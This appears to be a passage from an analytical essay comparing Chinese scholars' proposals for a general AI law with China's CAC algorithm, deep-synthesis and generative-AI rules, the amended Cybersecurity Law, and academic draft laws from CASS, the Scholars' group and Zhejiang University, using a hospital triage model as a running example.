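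That seems too pessimistic about what a regulator can do in the meantime. Even if nobody can say why the model put the woman near the bottom, the company can run it on thousands of past cases and count how often it misses heart attacks in women and in men. A legislator can require such a test without any theory of how the model works. A law limited to deep learning would also miss older statistical formulas, which could make the same mistake if trained on the same records. The EU's wider definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

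Mei's other object is more useful here. Mei holds that humans should remain in charge and that the relation should follow principles of human priority, safety and "non-humanisation" (非人化), which probably means not treating machines as people. This covers the nurses, who were part of the failure and whom a law on algorithms alone would miss. A duty based on human priority could require that a nurse be able to overrule the ranking and have enough time to do it.

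### Where the answers can be combined

One law can fairly easily combine the objects of regulation, since it can bind a company for how it builds a model and a hospital for how it uses the model. Wang Yi proposes a single statute, built on trust, with rules for algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance. Her principles include both graded classification and fit to context, so she doesn't choose between the strategies either.

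Xu and Zhang describe in more detail how the strategies might fit together. A national law would contain the rules common to all AI, and separate rules would cover medicine, finance, transport and other fields. Officials would set a system's level of risk within its context, based on how many people it affects, how mature the technology is, how likely an accident is, how far the harm could spread, and which interests it would damage and how badly. A national AI authority would coordinate the work, and the departments for each field would write the detailed rules.

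They want these levels to change, so that a driverless car could go from high risk to low as it improved. The hospital case is a reason for some caution. The nurses stopped checking because the model was usually right, so a better model could leave them even less ready for its rare mistakes. Fewer errors wouldn't by themselves justify dropping the duty to check.

Any such compromise would leave some disagreements unresolved. Lin complains that risk management lets damage happen, and that complaint applies more to Ding's reliance on lawsuits after the event than to the EU's checks beforehand. Zheng's no-fault rule would make Ding's lawsuits easier to win, but somebody would have to decide which systems are high-risk, and Lin doubts that officials can do this well. *中國人工智能立法* adds that a law built only around a list of risks may stop reflecting what the technology can do.

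Ding and the EU also differ over how to regulate the supplier, and on this point the hospital case supports the EU's approach. A general law could require the company to test its model and disclose where it fails. Health officials could then decide how hospitals should try it out and how nurses should check it. If the law left the company mainly to regulate itself, the hospital might never learn about the missed heart attacks in the training records.

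## How do his proposals compare with the rules China has made?

China has regulated AI mainly through separate rules for particular technologies rather than a general law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the work on three of them between the end of 2021 and July 2023. A fourth text, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, followed in October 2025.

| Rule | Object of regulation | Who carries the duties | What decides how strict it is |
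|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022) | Algorithms that select, rank or push content online, or assign work | Companies that offer the service | Type of technology, then power to sway public opinion, number of users and similar factors |
| Deep synthesis (January 2023) | Software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video online | Companies that offer the service, their technical suppliers, and users | Type of technology, then power to sway opinion and the chance of misleading the public |
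| Generative AI services (August 2023) | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | Companies that offer the service | Type of technology, then power to sway opinion; ministries can add rules for their own fields |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended (January 2026) | AI research, infrastructure, ethics and safety in general | Mainly the state | No grading |

The first three rank fairly low. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, divide Chinese law into four tiers, with the legislature's statutes first and State Council regulations second. The CAC's rules are in the third tier, with those of other departments and local governments.

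Each of the three rules regulates several things at once. The recommendation rule covers algorithms, but its duties apply only when a company uses one to provide an online information service. The generative AI rule covers services, but it also requires companies to get their training data from lawful sources. Most duties fall on deployers, some of whom also built the system.

Han Xuzhi, who contributed to the 2024 symposium in Beihang's journal, attributes the rules' focus on services to the limits of the CAC's remit. He thinks a national law must also cover products, such as driverless cars and surgical robots. Although the triage model from the hospital case ranks people, it probably falls outside all three rules because it serves the hospital's own staff and is not an online service to the public. Medical device rules might still apply to it.

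Within each technology, the strictness of the rules depends largely on one kind of risk, the chance that a service will sway public opinion or mobilise people. Companies whose services could do this must register details of their algorithms with the CAC. According to Wang and colleagues, the register held more than 2,500 entries by August 2024, about three-quarters of them for deep synthesis.

That emphasis lends some support to Zhou Hanhua's complaint that officials treat AI as a matter of information content. But the rules also cover more than content. Under the recommendation rule, platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Platforms that assign deliveries by algorithm must protect their riders' pay and rest. Long called for social aims like these in 2019, although the internet regulator adopted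 them without reforming science and technology law.

The amended Cybersecurity Law looks more like Long's double structure. A single article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi Zhenfeng told *Legal Daily* that the AI provisions give a solid legal basis for healthy development and for trustworthy, controllable technology. That seems generous, because the article gives developers and deployers no specific duties. A bank, for example, could not use it to work out whether it may base lending decisions on postcodes.

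### Two drafts by scholars

These rules don't amount to a general AI law, but scholars have tried to write one. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a Model Law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It covers the research, development, provision and use of AI. A National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of products and services, chosen for their importance to the economy and society and the harm that attacks or misuse could cause.

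Anyone who wanted to develop or offer something on the list would need a permit first. Applicants would have to be legal entities established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, among other things. The office would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application. If a technical improvement or a new use changed the risk, the company would have to apply again. For anything not on the list, a company would only have to file information with the authorities.

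The second version relaxed this. Zhou Hui, a researcher at the academy, explains in the symposium that services off the list would have to file only once they had a certain number of users, and that pure research and development off the list wouldn't require filing at all. The drafters decided against sorting AI into risk levels because they feared that unclear standards would make it hard for companies to plan and raise their costs. A list is easier for a company to read than a scale, but it moves the difficulty to regulators, who still have to judge how dangerous each product is before they can write the list.

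The rival Scholars' Draft appeared in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attaches duties to developers, providers and users. Han, one of the drafters, argues that law can govern only human conduct, not technology itself. He also opposes dividing an AI law into rules for algorithms, computing power and data, arguing that the law would lose its purpose and become harder to distinguish from internet law. He would exempt pure research, free open-source releases, personal or household use, and military AI.

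This draft is strictest with "critical AI" (关键人工智能). Zhang Linghan defines this in the symposium as AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of ability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties to assess and disclose risks and to prepare for emergencies. The authorities would revise the classification as the technology changed. The draft also has separate rules for nine kinds of AI, including medical AI, AI in the courts and driverless cars, so it regulates by sector as well as by risk.

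Under the Scholars' Draft, the triage model would count as critical AI because patients' lives depend on it. Under the Model Law, how it was regulated would depend on whether officials had put such software on the list. The Scholars' Draft would also give people significantly affected by an AI product the right to an explanation, and the right to reject a decision made by AI alone and have it redone with human participation. These rights would help the woman with the heart attack only if she knew that a model had ranked her. The draft's detailed duty to inform is owed to "users", who may be the hospital's staff rather than patients.

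Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. That contrast is fair for the first version of the Model Law, but the exemptions in the second version narrow the difference. Both drafts also have a chapter on promoting AI through public computing power, shared data and financial support. The Scholars' Draft would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that they use it for a different purpose, don't unreasonably harm the owner and mark the source.

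Zhang and colleagues list seven drafters, and Long isn't among them. His Beihang colleague Zhao Jingwu is, but Zhao wanted the law to emphasise innovation more, so his involvement isn't evidence of Long's views. DigiChina's text credits the Model Law to the academy's research group and names no individuals at the top, so it's unclear whether Long contributed.

### From "no urgency" to faster legislation

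The government's interest in a general AI law has faded. In June 2023, as Zheng Zhifeng recalls in the symposium, the State Council's work plan included preparations to submit a draft to the legislature. Less than two years later, Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the National People's Congress's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum that the legislature saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). He also indicated reluctance to draw on the EU's risk-based approach.

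The State Council changed the pace again in May 2026, when its annual plan, which *Legal Daily* quotes, called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The plan also called for laws on important uses of AI and on what AI systems have in common, including data, computing power and algorithms. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was less firm. Under it, the responsible bodies were to press ahead with research and drafting, and lawmakers would review the result as circumstances allowed.

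The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised in July to speed up the AI Law, as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. On 3 November one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise and also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") noted the next day that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

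The government doesn't appear to have published a draft of the AI law. In China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), the senior prosecutor Liu Taizong said in early November that prosecutors would help to advance the law. The legislature's Standing Committee ended a session on 6 November without passing an AI law, although it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

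Work on narrower rules has continued. In August 2026 lawmakers reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles (Xinhua, *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for comments on twelve measures on data for AI. Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) says the measures would apply property rights in data to its use in AI, encourage companies to pay for data, and set up controls on risks from the output of AI companies' systems.

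Officials therefore seem to want a general law together with laws on the ingredients of AI and on particular uses. Zheng recommended much the same arrangement in 2024, with a general law that deliberately left gaps for narrower laws to fill. It is still unclear whether the general law will sort systems by risk. Zhou's remark was about the EU's method and came more than a year before the 2026 plans.

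### Zhejiang University's draft

Another group of scholars has since proposed a more elaborate way to decide how strict the rules should be, in a 99-article draft AI law that Zhejiang University released on 24 September 2026. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, explains the draft's central idea in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's expert draft of an AI law released"). Sun thinks danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is, and the task people give it.

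The draft grades a system's capacity to act on four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. A second four-level scale grades "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy, the ability to notice unusual inputs and the means for a human to take over. The draft also sorts tasks into three levels of impact, and any task that affects life or health counts as high-impact by default. Assessors would examine a particular version of a system in a particular use, and reassess it when either changed. A system that did badly could move to simpler tasks.

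For the hospital, this is better than a fixed label. Assessors would have to check whether this version of the model recognises heart attacks in women well enough to rank patients, and a retrained version would need a new assessment. But the three scales produce 48 combinations, and Sun accepts that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Lin Huanmin's doubt that regulators can classify risks applies strongly here. In *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang's draft AI law: how to draw legal boundaries for AI"), scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many advance procedures. A scheme with so many grades could easily make both problems worse.

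The university released a second version on 7 November, with rules for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks for someone. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* ("Zhejiang University releases version 2.0 of its draft AI law"), illustrates the rules with food delivery. A user who asks an agent to compare prices at two restaurants hasn't authorised it to order. If an agent pays twice for one meal, investigators would have to establish whether the agent sent the instruction twice or the payment system carried it out twice.

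The model's provider, the company that assembles the agent, the supplier of its tools and the deployer would each have duties for the part they control. They would pay for harm according to their fault, control and contribution to it. The company that deals with the user would have to accept the complaint even if the error arose elsewhere, but it wouldn't necessarily have to pay. The agent would not become a legal person, a position Liu Yanhong defended in 2019.

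If Long's "autonomous technology" means technology that operates by itself, AI agents are probably the clearest example yet. The Zhejiang drafters deal with them largely by asking who authorised an action and who controlled each step, and they rely on the existing Civil Code where an agent exceeds its authority. They find much to add to the law without needing a new account of what technology law is for.

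### Parallels with Long, and the question of influence

The 2019 abstract allows only Long's paradigm to be compared with China's rules and drafts. They are closest to it in pursuing social and economic aims together. Both of the earlier scholars' drafts support industry and impose duties to protect people, and Zhang Linghan says the Scholars' Draft puts ethics review first among its principles.

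The Model Law also comes close to Long's proposals on institutions. Its National AI Office would be responsible for both developing and managing AI. That would end the split between promoting technology and dealing with its damage, which Long blames in the strongest version of his argument. China's existing arrangements are more mixed. The planning agency now promises safety standards as well as growth, but the internet regulator led the work on the three rules that bind AI companies most directly.

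China's rules differ most clearly from Long's proposals in the branch of law that took the lead. Long expected AI legislation to lead science and technology law, but the binding rules grew out of the regulation of online services, and the legislature put its AI article in a cybersecurity statute. Officials have also moved in small steps, as Zhou Hanhua advised. In their phrase "healthy development", development is the goal and health is a condition on it. Long might find that order of priorities too close to the old paradigm.

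None of the parallels is good evidence that Long influenced the rules. Drafters could have taken the idea of combining social and economic aims from the State Council's 2017 plan, from Zhang Shouwen or from the EU. The National Data Administration's measures on property rights in data cover the same subject as Long's 2017 study, but that doesn't show that officials drew on it.
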